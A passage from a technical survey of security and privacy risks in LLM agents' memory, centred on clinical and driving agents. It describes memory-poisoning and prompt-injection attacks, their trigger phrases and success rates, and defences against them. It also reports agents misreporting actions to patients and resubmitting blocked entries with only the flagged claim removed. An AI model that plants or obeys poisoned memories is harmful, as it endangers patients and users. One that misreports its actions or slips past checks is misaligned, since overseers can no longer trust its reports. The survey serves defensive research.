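The second row covers only cases in which the agent had saved the content. Multiplying the two rates for each kind of attack and averaging the results gives an overall success rate of about 5% for OpenClaw and 43% for HERMES. Both used the same base model, so the difference must come from their design. HERMES saves more freely and condenses its memory after only 2,200 characters. It also puts its saved memory into the prompt at the start of every session, whereas OpenClaw reads its memory only when the model calls a search tool.

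In one kind of attack in MPBench, the attacker invents an account of a past success in the format the agent uses for its own experiences. The invented account resembles the experience records of EHRAgent. By the same multiplication, the attack worked in about 4% of cases on OpenClaw and 26% on HERMES. Dash and colleagues tested only one base model, GPT-OSS-120B, and left out memory shared between users, so these figures don't cover MINJA.

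*MemoryDojo* keeps the agent the same and changes the memory system. The researchers put one instruction from an attacker into a tool's output during the first task. The agent then carried on with ordinary tasks, and they counted how many of these it used to do what the attacker wanted. They tried a plain instruction and one that a language model had refined for each memory system. In a further test, the memory already held around 50 harmless conversations, and the tasks came from several subject areas instead of one. These are the results for GPT-5.6-Luna:

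| Memory system | Form of memory | Plain instruction | Refined instruction | After a long harmless history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | Linked notes | 21.0% | 44.0% | 4.7% |
| Memora | Facts linked to original episodes | 20.4% | 29.8% | 5.3% |
| Letta | Layers, with a core always in the prompt | 15.3% | 46.3% | 0.0% |
| Mem0 | Extracted facts | 7.9% | 21.0% | 2.6% |
| Graphiti | Graph of relations | 7.8% | 9.3% | 1.5% |

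A-MEM searches notes on whole sessions, and Memora can return the original episode, so the attacker's wording often comes back intact. Graphiti's search returns short statements about how things are related. In one run that the researchers inspected, Graphiti had stored the instruction word for word, but its search results did not include it. EHRAgent and Agent-Driver return whole records, so they are closer to A-MEM and Memora in this respect.

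Mem0's rewriting of entries stopped AgentPoison in Gowda's test but gave only partial protection here, probably because an instruction in plain language can survive paraphrasing.

The planted instruction also spread, because when the agent followed it, the saved record of that task could contain another copy, much as a stored mistake spreads through error propagation. With the refined instruction and A-MEM, 63% of the later tasks that retrieved any poisoned material retrieved at least one of these copies.

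A long harmless history weakened the attack in every system, and Letta went from the most affected to unaffected. Memora's rate per task was only 5.3%, but in 45% of its runs the agent did what the attacker wanted at least once.

*MemForm* (Pan, Shao and colleagues, 2026) examines a further weakness in agents that condense their experience. The researchers had six recent models write a policy from a set of past experiences and then answer questions that the models could answer correctly without the attack. False records misled the models, but so did genuine records of successful tasks when the researchers chose which ones the agent kept or the order in which it processed them.

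| Records behind the policy | Correct behaviour, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Correct behaviour, Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| All available records | 96% | 94% |
| A misleading selection of them | 29% | 48% |
| A fixed set in random order | 78% | 84% |
| The same set in a misleading order | 42% | 62% |

Pan and colleagues measured what happens once an attacker has this control, but didn't estimate how often an outsider could get it. User ratings are one plausible way to get it. If an agent deletes records that lead to poor ratings, anyone who can give ratings has some influence over which records remain. Processing order matters less for a bank of separate cases such as EHRAgent's, because its search ranks records by similarity rather than arrival time.

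### Attempts outside the laboratory

The best-documented real attempts to plant records are a form of marketing. In 60 days of email traffic, Microsoft (2026) found 50 different prompts from 31 companies, written to plant favourable memories in people's AI assistants. The companies hid the prompts behind buttons labelled "Summarize with AI". Clicking one opens the user's assistant with a request already filled in, to summarize the page and remember the company as a trusted source. The companies were real businesses in more than a dozen industries, including health and finance, and one sold security products. Microsoft traced the practice to freely available tools that add such buttons to a website.

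These were attempts, and Microsoft gives no figures for how many people clicked or how many assistants kept the memory. It says the results varied between assistants and over time, and that several behaviours people had reported earlier no longer worked in Copilot, its own assistant. Its examples of serious harm are hypothetical, such as one in which a business owner loses the company's reserves on cryptocurrency after biased advice.

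Dash and colleagues also cite reports of memory poisoning in Google's Gemini and Amazon Bedrock, a service for building AI applications. None of these cases involves a driving agent or one that writes queries for a hospital database. Agent-Driver, as published, would be hard to attack through ordinary use because nothing a passenger types or the car does adds records to its memory bank.

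## Private records that leak out of shared memory

When EHRAgent worked out how often patient 85895 had received a pH test, its prompt contained four past questions, each about a particular patient. The model needed these questions only as examples of how to count, but they also included the patients' ID numbers and treatments.

MIMIC-III is anonymised, so this exposed nobody. In a working hospital, a stored question could contain a name, a record number and a diagnosis. Even without its answer, a question can reveal private information. Anyone who reads "When was this patient's last HIV test?" learns that a clinician had a reason to ask. If clinicians share a memory bank, as in the MINJA poisoning attack, one clinician's questions will enter prompts used to answer another's. *Observable Channels, Not Just Storage*, a 2026 paper on leaks from LLM agents, notes that records may become indirectly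 exposed once an agent retrieves them into its prompt. The model can then repeat them.

The problem hardly arises for Agent-Driver, whose records come from a public collection of drives.

### Extracting stored questions

In *Unveiling Privacy Risks in LLM Agent Memory*, Wang, He and colleagues (2025) tested whether an ordinary user could make an agent reveal what other people had asked it. The user could send questions and read the replies, but had no access to the memory bank. To succeed, the attack has to make the agent retrieve stored records and then include them in output the user can see.

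With 30 prompts, the tester recovered 50 of the 200 questions stored in EHRAgent's memory and 26 from a shopping agent's. EHRAgent normally retrieves four records per question, so 30 prompts could have retrieved at most 120 different records, and the 50 recovered were about 42% of that maximum.

The tester recovered 50 records when the search used edit distance, as EHRAgent was designed to do, but only 20 when it used embeddings from MiniLM, a small encoder. *Isolated but Exposed* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a later extraction study, suggests a reason. Requests that contain the same command have similar embeddings even when they mention different subjects, so the search keeps returning the same records. Edit distance compares spelling, so requests with much the same meaning can still match different records.

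The same number of prompts should also expose more questions from a larger memory bank, because fewer of the retrieved records will be repeats. Those questions will probably be a smaller share of the total.

In a hospital, an attacker with a staff login may already be allowed to query the same patients' records. A leak is more serious when staff have access to different patients, or when a leaked question reveals what a colleague suspected.

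### Disclosure without an attacker

Agents with pooled memory also retrieve other people's records in ordinary use. In *Whose Credential Is It?*, Liu and colleagues (2026) filled a shared store with 763 logins belonging to 99 simulated users of everyday apps. In their main set-up, the agent retrieved five notes per task. For 84.7% of the apps the tasks required, those notes included another user's login. Across 54 combinations of note style, search query, search method and number of notes, the figure ranged from 28.9% to 99.6%.

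The agents rarely used these logins. In 60 tasks, an agent based on a DeepSeek model never acted in another user's account when the notes described earlier sessions, and did so three times when the notes were worded as facts about the current user. Agents made this mistake far more often when the memory lacked the user's own login for an app and presented someone else's as the user's. Each of the seven models tested then acted in the wrong account in 28 to 33 of 35 runs.

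Naming the owner in each note prevented most of the misuse. When the owner's name was the only thing added, misuse fell from 92 of 305 runs to 1. A wrong name restored much of the misuse, so the name has to come from a reliable source, such as the login system.

These results are less reassuring for health records. Unlike a stranger's password in the prompt, which does no harm until the agent uses it, a diagnosis can do harm as soon as the wrong person reads it.

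*GateMem* (2026) tests this kind of disclosure in simulated hospitals, offices, schools and households. In the hospital part, people with different roles add information to one memory and then ask the agent questions. A relative may be allowed to know the time of an appointment, for example, but not a laboratory result. The agent knows who is asking and has the relevant access rules. These are the hospital results for GPT-5.4:

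| Use of memory | Permitted requests answered correctly | Failures to protect restricted information |
|---|---|---|
| Whole history in the prompt | 91.4% | 10.4% |
| Ordinary retrieval | 64.8% | 25.0% |
| Retrieval with access rules | 37.1% | 10.9% |
| A-MEM | 65.7% | 24.0% |
| Mem0 | 38.1% | 28.1% |

Adding access rules to retrieval more than halved the failures, but the filter also removed useful evidence and made the agent refuse too often, so it answered far fewer of the requests it should have.

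The agent protected information better when its prompt contained the whole history than when it used ordinary retrieval, even though the whole history included every secret. One reason may be that a search returning only a few records often misses the evidence the agent needs to decide what to withhold. However, the hospital histories averaged only about 200 short messages, and a real hospital could not fit all its past questions into one prompt.

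Many failures came from indirect questions. In one example, a relative asked whether a patient's chart was for dermatology or for a sexually transmitted infection. The agent labelled its reply as redacted but confirmed that the chart was for the infection.

*PiSAs* (Gupta, Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues, 2026), another benchmark for agents with several users, attributes the remaining leaks mainly to the models' own judgement. Even leading models did not reliably filter out inappropriate content or restrict information to the people entitled to it. This is a good reason to decide who may see a record before passing it to the model.

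An agent can also leak a record without mentioning it. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026) describes tests of whether an observer could tell from routine output which personal memories, such as a pregnancy, were in the prompt. In one example, the observer did better than chance even though the output never discussed the memory. A check that only looks for names and diagnoses in the reply would miss such a leak.

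### A separate memory for each user or team

The most direct remedy is to stop the search from returning other people's records. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes experiments with simulated users in which any one of three measures could block this kind of leak: dividing the store by user, filtering the search by owner, or checking who owned each retrieved record before it entered the prompt. In the login study, only dividing the store by user removed the exposure completely.

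The cost is that users no longer benefit from one another's experience. Wang, Unal and colleagues (2026), in *Who Remembers What?*, measured this with five simulated users and seven agents, mostly on programming and spreadsheet tasks. The table shows the gain in success rate over having no memory, in percentage points:

| Who can read a stored lesson | All tasks | Tasks tried before only by other users with other agents |
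|---|---|---|
| One user with one agent | 4.3 | 1.6 |
| One user with any agent | 8.8 | 3.3 |
| Everyone | 11.5 | 8.9 |
| Depends on the lesson | 16.3 | 13.9 |

Giving each user a separate memory lowered scores by less than three points overall compared with sharing everything, but by more than five on the tasks in the last column. Many of the tasks were repeated, which helps separate memories because users can learn from their own earlier attempts.

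The last row is for MIXUA, a system that splits each run into a part that others could reuse and a part that must stay private. Two writers turn these parts into lessons, and lessons from the private part can go only into that user's own memory. The researchers planted private facts in the agents' working files, then searched for them in memory that other users could read. At most 0.02% of these checks found a planted fact. Users' preferences, such as how they wanted documents laid out, leaked in 3.6% of checks.

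MIXUA can make a lesson available to one user or to all users, but not to a group. A hospital would need groups, because a care team shares access to patient records that other staff may not view. Wang, Unal and colleagues leave group sharing to future work.

Even if each clinician had a separate memory bank, an earlier patient's details could still appear in a prompt about a new one, because each bank covers many patients. The clinician reading the answer would at least have asked about both patients, but may no longer have the right to see the earlier patient's record.

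According to Gao and colleagues, systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Mem0 tie each memory to one user, which prevents other users from extracting it. But an agent may copy a retrieved record into a call to an outside tool, and whoever runs the tool receives it. In simulations with agents based on GPT-5-mini, a malicious tool obtained 80% of a user's records when users could trigger it without limit, and 47% with 20 triggers.

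### Health-privacy law and the removal of identifiers

US law does not forbid using one patient's information to treat another. The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) says a doctor may disclose a patient's information to another provider who is treating a member of the patient's family, because the main privacy rule, which comes from the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), allows the use of health information to treat others.

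An agent that retrieves an old question to help treat a new patient might therefore comply with the rule. This is less clear for questions about costs or research, which are not treatment. The HHS answer also assumes a provider who requests information to care for a particular patient, whereas EHRAgent retrieves a record because its wording resembles the new question.

A hospital can reduce the problem by removing identifiers before storage. *Methods for De-identification of PHI* (HHS, 2021) sets out two accepted methods. In one, an expert determines that the risk of identifying anyone is very small. The other, called safe harbor, requires removing specified identifiers. The Network for Public Health Law (2020) explains that safe harbor allows a hospital to replace identifiers with category names or pseudonyms. The method covers medical record numbers and the dates of tests and treatments.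 It does not allow a hospital to keep part of an identifier, such as the last four digits of a Social Security number.

For EHRAgent, replacing patient numbers with a placeholder could also improve the search. In the earlier heparin example, the question about the first dose ranked above the one about another patient's last dose because changing the patient number took five edits. If the agent uses the same placeholder in the new question and all the stored ones, the distance to the last-dose question falls from five to zero, and the correct program ranks first.

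Removing names and numbers may not be enough to keep records private, because other details can link them. *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?* (2026) examines agents that combine facts from separate sessions into sensitive information that no single record contains. Removing the cues that connected the records reduced disclosure for three kinds of memory, even though the service, site and date remained visible. In a hospital, a rare operation mentioned in two questions could be such a cue.

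The agent may also have copied a record before anyone removes the identifiers. *Memorization by Design in Foundation-Model Agents* (2026) warns that deleting a raw record can leave the same information in summaries, embeddings and caches. It also found that storing summaries made extraction much harder and reduced personalisation only slightly. This finding may not apply to EHRAgent, because its demonstrations depend on complete programs.

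Filtering can also make an agent less useful. In the conversations that *Disclosure Begets Disclosure* (2026) studied, memory improved the agent's replies but eventually led users to reveal more about themselves. Filtering reduced the leakage but also made the replies worse.

### Code templates without patient values

Another option is to store only the program, with blanks in place of the patient number, dates and other values. The new question supplies these values, so the template should be nearly as useful as the original program. The values have to be removed from the program as well as the question, because both contain the patient number.

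A template can still carry one user's choices over to another user. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *No Attacker Needed*, using a version of EHRAgent with shared memory and GPT-4o as the base model. In one of their examples, a user asks for the most frequent laboratory tests, with microbiology cultures included, and the agent stores the solution. When another user asks for the most frequent laboratory tests without mentioning cultures, the agent includes them anyway.

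The researchers wrote 25 such conventions for the two hospital databases and paired them with related questions that the agent could answer correctly without them. They then had a language model clean each record before storage by removing instructions that applied only to the original user. The table shows how often the stored convention spoiled a later answer:

| Kind of convention | MIMIC-III, uncleaned | MIMIC-III, cleaned | eICU, uncleaned | eICU, cleaned |
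|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning of a term | 59% | 28% | 89% | 63% |
| Rounding, grouping or similar | 69% | 47% | 67% | 7% |
| Overall procedure | 44% | 41% | 64% | 50% |
| All | 60% | 41% | 71% | 33% |

The researchers chose the later questions because they were likely to be affected, so these rates don't measure how common the problem would be in a hospital. Cleaning the text is not enough to prevent it. For example, cleaning removed the sentence asking for rounded costs but left the rounding function in the program, and the model copied that function.

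Rounding is a single function call, so software could in principle find and remove it. A procedural convention, such as counting each patient once instead of every event, is harder to remove because it affects the whole program's structure. Blanking out patient values would leave both in place.

Most of the resulting errors would be hard for a clinician to detect. With uncleaned memory, 98% of the failures on eICU were wrong answers and 2% were missing answers. On MIMIC-III, where more complicated tables made altered programs more likely to break, 59% of the failures were wrong answers.

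Yang and colleagues suggest having the agent write new code from a cleaned description instead of reusing the old program. This would remove both the patient's details and the hidden conventions, but the agent would lose the worked code that EHRAgent's memory was built to provide.

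## Tool calls and the checks between a plan and its effect

Software or a person can stop a badly copied plan at several points before it changes a hospital record or moves a car.

A task from MedAgentBench, which tests agents on hospital records, shows where these points are. The agent looks up a patient's latest potassium level and, if it is below 3.5, orders 10 units of potassium for every 0.1 below. A patient at 3.2 should therefore get 30. Suppose the agent retrieves the case of a patient at 3.1 and copies that patient's dose of 40. Its proposed call contains a patient number, a drug code and the wrong dose, and software can check all three against the record. The agent's login then determines whether it may place orders. If it may, the server stores the order and returns a confirmation, which goes into the prompt as feedback. Someone can cancel the order until a nurse gives the potassium.

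### What a read-only login prevents

In the AgentPoison tests, planted records led EHRAgent to write commands that delete a patient's data. EHRAgent only answers questions, so a read-only database login is enough for it, and the database would reject a delete command sent under that login.

The MINJA attack would still work, because looking up patient B when the clinician asked about patient A is an ordinary read. The clinician would see the wrong patient's prescription and might act on it. Restricting the query tool to patient numbers that appear in the question would block the patient swaps but not the medication swaps.

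Models can't be trusted to make this check. In *Clinical Agents Don’t Care*, agents copied diagnosis codes from visit headers into patient records, in batches of ten visits by one patient. The researchers replaced one header with another patient's. GPT-4.1 flagged the mismatch in 17.4% of runs, and never when only one digit of the record number was wrong. GPT-5-chat flagged no mismatches, though it sometimes left out a response. These are older models, but a line of ordinary code can compare two record numbers, so there is little reason to leave the check to any model.

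### Agents that place orders

MedAgentBench has 300 tasks written by physicians. Agents use the FHIR standard to access a server with the records of 100 patients. Some tasks only require the agent to find information, while others require it to record a measurement, request a test or order a drug.

The best model in the original test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, completed 69.67% of the tasks. In *MedAgentBench v2*, Chen, Postelnik and colleagues raised this to 91% with GPT-4.1, mainly by giving the agent better tools and instructions. They then added a memory. After a failure, a language model compared the agent's answer with the correct one and wrote a short correction, which stayed in the prompt for all later tasks. The success rate rose to 98%, but the memory relied on an answer key, as EHRAgent's did, and the later tasks were variations on the same ten types. On 300 tasks of new types, the agent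 scored 88.67%.

These figures measure only whether the agent wrote the right request, because MedAgentBench never carries requests out. Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) explain in *Same Patient, Different Order* that the benchmark only checks that a request is readable and then returns a success message to the agent. In their 1,000 runs, the agents issued 189 requests for tests or referrals, and none of them were on the server afterwards. Some requests went to an address that the real server would have rejected.

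Bellibatlu and colleagues also gave agents the same task five times with nothing changed. Llama-3.1-8B, run at a setting that allows some randomness, placed an order at least once in 43 tasks, and its orders differed between runs in all 43. In 28 of these tasks, the runs differed in a code, a recorded value or a dose, and in 26 the agent sometimes placed no order. A single pass or fail result would have hidden much of this variation. Both models in the study were small, so the rates are weak evidence about leading models.

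*PhysicianBench* (Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on a server that stores what they write to it. Its 100 tasks are adapted from real cases in which a family doctor consulted a specialist. A task takes 27 tool calls on average, and the grading software checks the server for the resulting orders.

| Model | Completed in a single run | Completed in all three runs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 46% | 28% |
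| Claude Opus 4.6 | 32% | 18% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 29% | 18% |
| GPT-5.4 | 28% | 13% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 19% | 6% |

Newer models would presumably do better. The gap between the two columns matters more for safety than either column alone, since a hospital that saw GPT-5.5 succeed once could not count on it succeeding again. Averaged over the models, half of the failed steps were errors of clinical reasoning, and a fifth were errors in carrying out actions. In the usual action error, the agent wrote the correct order in its notes but never placed it, which did not damage the record but could harm the patient.

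### Checking a call before it runs

In *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, Hong, She and colleagues (2026) argue that developers leave too much to the model's judgement. In one benchmark, an airline agent can cancel a flight that the passenger has already taken, because the rule against this is only in the prompt. They found that fixed software rules could enforce 74% of the safety and security requirements in three benchmarks, including MedAgentBench. Nearly all of that 74% needed only a simple check, usually of a tool call's arguments.

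When the requirements were only in the prompt, agents violated enforceable ones in 20 to 78% of tasks. The software rules eliminated a large class of these violations without lowering the completion rate. Hong and colleagues suggest that the agent can learn from a refusal what was wrong and try again. Switching from GPT-4o to GPT-5 also cut the share of runs with violations from 52% to 20% on one benchmark, but a better model does not guarantee compliance.

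A rule catches only the errors its writer anticipated. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (Ghafouri, 2026) tested whether a set of rules and six language models could find errors in copies of correct MedAgentBench runs, with one error put into each copy. The last column gives the share of errors that most of the six models flagged when they could see the whole run.

| Error | Rules | Majority of models |
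|---|---|---|
| Wrong patient | 100% | 100% |
| Dose ten times too high or low | 100% | 100% |
| Right number, wrong unit | 30% | 100% |
| Wrong code for a drug, test or referral | 0% | 100% |
| Order placed without the required laboratory test | 100% | 95% |
| Order contradicts the laboratory result | 100% | 85% |
| Agent reports an order it never sent | 100% | 90% |
| Agent misreports a value from the record | 70% | 35% |
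| All | 71% | 87% |

Together the two methods found 97%. Misreported values are the most worrying category for an agent like EHRAgent, which produces only an answer. In some of these cases the models noted in their explanations that the value contradicted the record, yet still classed the run as safe. They were worse at finding such errors when they were shown the agent's reasoning. When they saw only the final answer, they flagged over half of the correct runs and could not tell correct runs from incorrect ones.

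The rules' false-alarm rate is unknown because a correct run was included in the comparison only if it passed the rules. Ghafouri's models also judged finished runs, whereas a live system would have to judge each action before it took effect.

*Safeguarding Agentic AI in Radiology Workflows* (Eminovic, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) tested such checks in October 2026 with six recent models. The agents wrote three kinds of entry in a simulated radiology system, such as a summary of who had been told about a finding. In about half of the cases, one document contained a plausible but misleading statement. One letter, for example, placed a collapsed lung on the wrong side. With ordinary permissions only, Claude Sonnet 5.5 completed the most tasks correctly (77%) and GLM-5.3 the fewest (49%).

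| Checks before each write | Runs with a serious error |
|---|---|
| Permissions only | 19.4% |
| Permissions and 11 fixed rules | 16.7% |
| Permissions, rules and a language model | 13.2% |

The rules alone may have had no effect, since the uncertainty range for their improvement includes zero. All the checks together removed about a third of the serious errors, far less than Ghafouri's 97%. This is probably because Ghafouri planted clear-cut errors in finished runs, while these agents made their own mistakes and could try again after a refusal. In a quarter of the runs where a check correctly blocked something, a serious error still got through. Sometimes the agent deleted only the claim the check had flagged and resubmitted the rest.

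Misleading statements are the closest thing in this experiment to a bad retrieved case. The agents had opened the misleading document about as often in successful runs as in failed ones, and over half of the false statements they then wrote cited it. Eminovic and colleagues conclude that the agents saw the information and misjudged it. Rules that verify where a statement comes from cannot help much when the source is genuine but wrong. A stronger checking model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, did not reduce errors further in the two agents tried with it.

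### Lost replies and orders that need undoing

Even a correct call can go wrong after the agent sends it. Suppose the server stores the order for 30 units of potassium, but its reply never arrives. If the agent assumes the order failed and sends it again, the patient's record will contain orders for 60 units in total.

Zhan, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *MedToolFault and MedGuard*, deliberately created this situation and others, such as a reply that contains another patient's data. With one small model, Qwen3-8B, simply retrying produced 51 duplicates in 60 trials, while their remedy, MedGuard, produced none. MedGuard compares the matching records from before and after the lost reply to find out whether the order went through, and it also checks that returned data belong to the right patient. On tasks that the agents could complete without faults, it raised success under faults by 14 to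 47 percentage points, depending on the model.

The remedy has limits. All four models tested with MedGuard failed every one of 60 trials when the server had stored an order but did not show it in searches for a while. Forbidden changes to the record also became much more common with two of the weaker models, since an agent that gets further with its tasks has more chances to write something wrong. With Llama-3.1-8B, these changes rose from 125 to 174 of 202 cases.

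Agents can also misreport what a tool did. *PatientAgentBench* (2026), a test of assistants that deal directly with patients, found agents based on Claude models telling patients that an appointment was on July 2 when the tool had booked July 3. A weaker agent sometimes reported an action it had never taken, so a patient could believe a prescription was on its way when nobody had ordered it.

Agents can also make mistakes when they undo an action. Chen, Postelnik and colleagues asked their agent to cancel the older of two duplicate heparin orders, but it did not know that cancelling an order in FHIR means submitting the same drug with the status "cancelled". In another task it cancelled one order for an anti-nausea drug but missed a second, which gave the drug's name only in free text. A hospital that relies on reversal therefore needs a log of every write, so that someone can find all the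 orders that came from a bad record. Even with a log, the hospital cannot reverse a dose that the patient has already taken.

### Safety layers for driving

A car's movements are even harder to undo, so the check has to come before the car moves. Agent-Driver's collision check moves a path away from obstacles, but it would not catch the needless stop that AgentPoison's planted scenes cause, because a car standing still on an empty motorway doesn't overlap anything ahead of it.

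Responsibility-sensitive safety, a set of rules that the driving-technology company Mobileye published in 2017, adds a minimum distance between cars. For a car following another in the same lane, the distance is

d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² / (2b) − u² / (2B)

where v is the speed of the car behind and u that of the car in front. The formula assumes the worst: the front car brakes as hard as it can (B), while the rear car accelerates at a for its reaction time ρ and then brakes at only a moderate rate b. With both cars at 30 metres per second, ρ = 0.5 seconds, a = 2, b = 6 and B = 8, the distance is about 39 metres. This catches a plan that follows too closely, which a test for overlap would miss until the last moment. But the rule makes the rear car responsible for the gap. If Agent-Driver stops for no reason, it has kept its distance from everything in front, and the rule has no objection.

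Lin, Illing and Althoff (2025), in *SanDRA*, put a stricter check behind a language model. The model receives a description of the scene and ranks several pairs of actions, each combining a change of speed with a choice of lane. Software translates each pair into a logical formula φ and adds formal versions of traffic rules. It then estimates R(k), the set of all positions and speeds that the car could have at time step k while obeying φ and avoiding the space that other road users may occupy. An action passes if

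R(k) is not empty for every k from 0 to h

where h is the last step considered. If a lane change leaves the car nowhere safe to be after two seconds, the set is empty at that step and the software rejects the lane change. It tries the pairs in order and uses the first that passes. If none does, or if the model answers too late, the car follows a fail-safe path that needs no language model. That covers the long delays of DiLu and the models in the cone test, at the price of a car that often falls back on its emergency plan.

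The guarantee has two limits. First, the software can't compute the set exactly, so it uses a slightly larger one. An empty set therefore proves that the action is unsafe, but if the set isn't empty, a path planner must still find a safe path inside it. Second, the result depends on the predictions for other road users. Like the other two calculations, this one leaves out any pedestrian the cameras missed.

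SanDRA would prevent a needless halt only if one of its traffic rules forbade it, and in the paper's illustration the approved action is to stop in the lane. An added rule could require a visible cause for hard braking. Enforcing it strictly would be risky, because the language model may have a good reason to brake that the detector has missed, such as the child following the ball. Limiting how sharply the car brakes when the software finds no cause seems a better compromise.

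### Tool descriptions that mislead

All of these layers depend on the tools being sound. An agent chooses its tools by reading short descriptions of them, and *FuncPoison* (Long and Li, 2025) showed that someone who can alter those descriptions can steer the choice. In the attack, a misleading description leads the agent to call a false tool, which returns false information about the scene. Every later step uses that information, so the reasoning can look normal while the plan is wrong.

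They tested it on Agent-Driver and on a version of AgentThink that they had split into several cooperating agents. These are the results for Agent-Driver:

| Measure | No attack | FuncPoison |
|---|---|---|
| Average distance from human path | 1.46 m | 10.52 m |
| Collision rate | 0.25% | 4.58% |
| Path strayed over 3 m, or collided | 15.5% | 86.3% |
| Path strayed over 6 m, or collided | 2.5% | 82.3% |

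These figures include a baseline, unlike AgentPoison's end-to-end figures, so we can tell that the attack caused most of the deviation. Few of the altered paths led to a collision. Long and Li report that the attack also worked against several defences. Most of these defences check for suspicious text from outside the system, whereas tool descriptions are part of it.

The attacker needs to change the car's software library, which requires a great deal of access. The realistic route is a tampered tool package from an outside supplier. Developers already guard against this in ordinary software with measures such as reviewing each change and accepting only signed files. They would need to treat the tool descriptions as carefully as the code.

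### Asking a person to confirm

Developers of medical agents often leave the last check to a clinician. Chen, Postelnik and colleagues want agents to present drug orders as recommendations and let a physician decide. The agent described in EMJ's *EHR-integrated AI agent boosts clinical decisions* also leaves its treatment recommendations for a physician to approve, though its developers have tested it only in simulation.

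The tests of agents above don't show how often a physician would notice a wrong action, because no clinician approved the actions in them. *ClinGuard* (2026), a proposal for supervising clinical agents, warns that human review depends on attention and suffers from automation bias, the tendency to accept what a machine suggests, but it gives no rates either. The reliability of physician confirmation is therefore unknown, and a hospital should measure it before relying on it, for instance by inserting known errors into a trial.

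Human approval is probably a weak check on agents that copy past cases. A dose of 40 units of potassium looks normal on a confirmation screen, and the physician would have to look up the level of 3.2 and redo the calculation to see the mistake. With EHRAgent, the physician would have to approve a Python program.

Warnings could direct attention to doubtful cases, but most would be false. In Eminovic and colleagues' test, about two out of three blocked actions were correct. Ghafouri estimates that if one run in a hundred contains an error, only a quarter of the warnings from the best single model would be right. The agents in the radiology test could easily revise a blocked entry, but a busy clinician who has dismissed several false warnings may well dismiss a correct one.

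In a car, nobody can approve each three-second path before the next one is due, so a person has to supervise the driving instead. The researchers in the cone test kept a foot over the brake on a short, slow course, which is about the easiest kind of driving to supervise. On longer drives, attention wanders. When an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, its safety driver had been looking at a phone. Even an attentive driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react will travel 45 metres at 30 metres per second before touching a pedal.

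Eminovic and colleagues recommend that people focus on checking what software cannot verify, such as a statement that conflicts with another source. For the potassium order, the screen could show the physician the current patient's potassium level, the dosing rule and the past case that the agent copied, so that it is immediately clear that the earlier patient's level was 3.1.

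## Protecting the memory and controlling changes to it

A check on tool calls can stop one bad action, but the bad record that led to it stays in memory, and the agent may retrieve it again later. Other safeguards act earlier by screening the incoming question, limiting what the agent may store, or comparing the retrieved records with one another before the agent relies on them.

### Screening and rewriting the question

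Dong and colleagues tested a defense against their own MINJA attack by having GPT-4o read each question before the agent received it and flag anything suspicious. They gave GPT-4o either a prompt tailored to EHRAgent, with instructions to look for suggestions that one patient's data is stored under another's number, or a general prompt to flag any potential risk.

| Agent | Attacks caught, tailored prompt | Attacks caught, general prompt | Ordinary questions wrongly flagged, general prompt |
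|---|---|---|---|
| EHRAgent, MIMIC-III | 131 of 135 | 123 of 135 | 34 of 50 |
| EHRAgent, eICU | 130 of 135 | 121 of 135 | 3 of 50 |
| Shopping agent | 0 of 135 | 53 of 135 | 0 of 50 |
| Question-answering agent | 0 of 90 | 29 of 90 | 2 of 50 |

The tailored prompt works well for a developer who already knows what the attack looks like. The general prompt would block two-thirds of the ordinary MIMIC-III questions, which no hospital would accept. Any such screen also has to catch the attack early, because by the last round the attacker's question contains nothing to detect.

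Rewriting the question is a defence that doesn't require recognising an attack. AgentPoison depends on a trigger phrase that moves the question's embedding, so rewording the question may stop the trigger from working. On EHRAgent, rewording cut the end-to-end attack success rate from 58.3% to 17.0%, and normal accuracy rose slightly, from 72.9% to 75.1%. On Agent-Driver, it cut the success rate only from 56.8% to 50.0%, and on the question-answering agent the rate increased slightly.

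The triggers may explain the difference. The hospital agent's trigger, "mitchell stadiums", makes no sense in a question about a patient, so a model rewriting the question would probably drop it. The driving trigger, "Be safe and make a discipline", reads like clumsy advice, so a rewrite would probably keep its meaning. Filtering by perplexity, a measure of how unlikely a text is according to a language model, didn't help much with driving either. It nearly eliminated a rival attack whose triggers look like gibberish, but AgentPoison still succeeded in 47.2% of tests.

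Many developers already run defences against prompt injection and might expect them to protect the memory too, since prompt injections and attacks on memory both arrive in text that the agent reads. Dash and colleagues tested four of these defences on the attacks in MPBench. They separated attacks that contain a recognisable pattern, such as a command to remember something, from attacks that look like ordinary content.

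| Defence | Caught, telltale pattern | Caught, no pattern | Caught, all | Harmless texts wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 51.7% | 18.3% | 38.3% | 0.3% |
| DataFilter | 28.9% | 10.7% | 23.0% | 53.3% |
| CommandSans | 68.3% | 28.3% | 52.3% | 45.0% |
| PromptArmor | 84.4% | 42.5% | 67.7% | 1.0% |

PromptArmor, with a 70-billion-parameter model as its guard, did best but still missed most of the attacks without a pattern. One such attack is a network guide stating that re-entering one's login at a certain address is standard procedure. A genuine guide could contain the same sentence with a different address. The invented success stories in MPBench also belong to this group. Retraining PIGuard on memory attacks raised its overall rate to 47.7%, while adapting PromptArmor lowered its rate to 61.6%. Dash and colleagues conclude that the defence has to be placed where the agent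 writes to memory, starting with a precise statement of what the agent may store.

### Signed records

A memory entry's origin may show whether it can be trusted when its wording doesn't. Provenance is information about who or what produced an entry, and when. A plain label is easy to forge, however, and the MemoryGraft attack did this by planting entries marked "validated".

Sharma (2026), in *SMSR*, has a server sign each entry instead:

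signature = HMAC(K, content, session number, time)

HMAC is a standard function that computes a short code from a secret key and a text, here a memory record. Without the key, an attacker has practically no chance of producing the right code, and changing one character of the record invalidates its code. When the agent searches its memory, software recomputes each code and skips any record whose stored code doesn't match.

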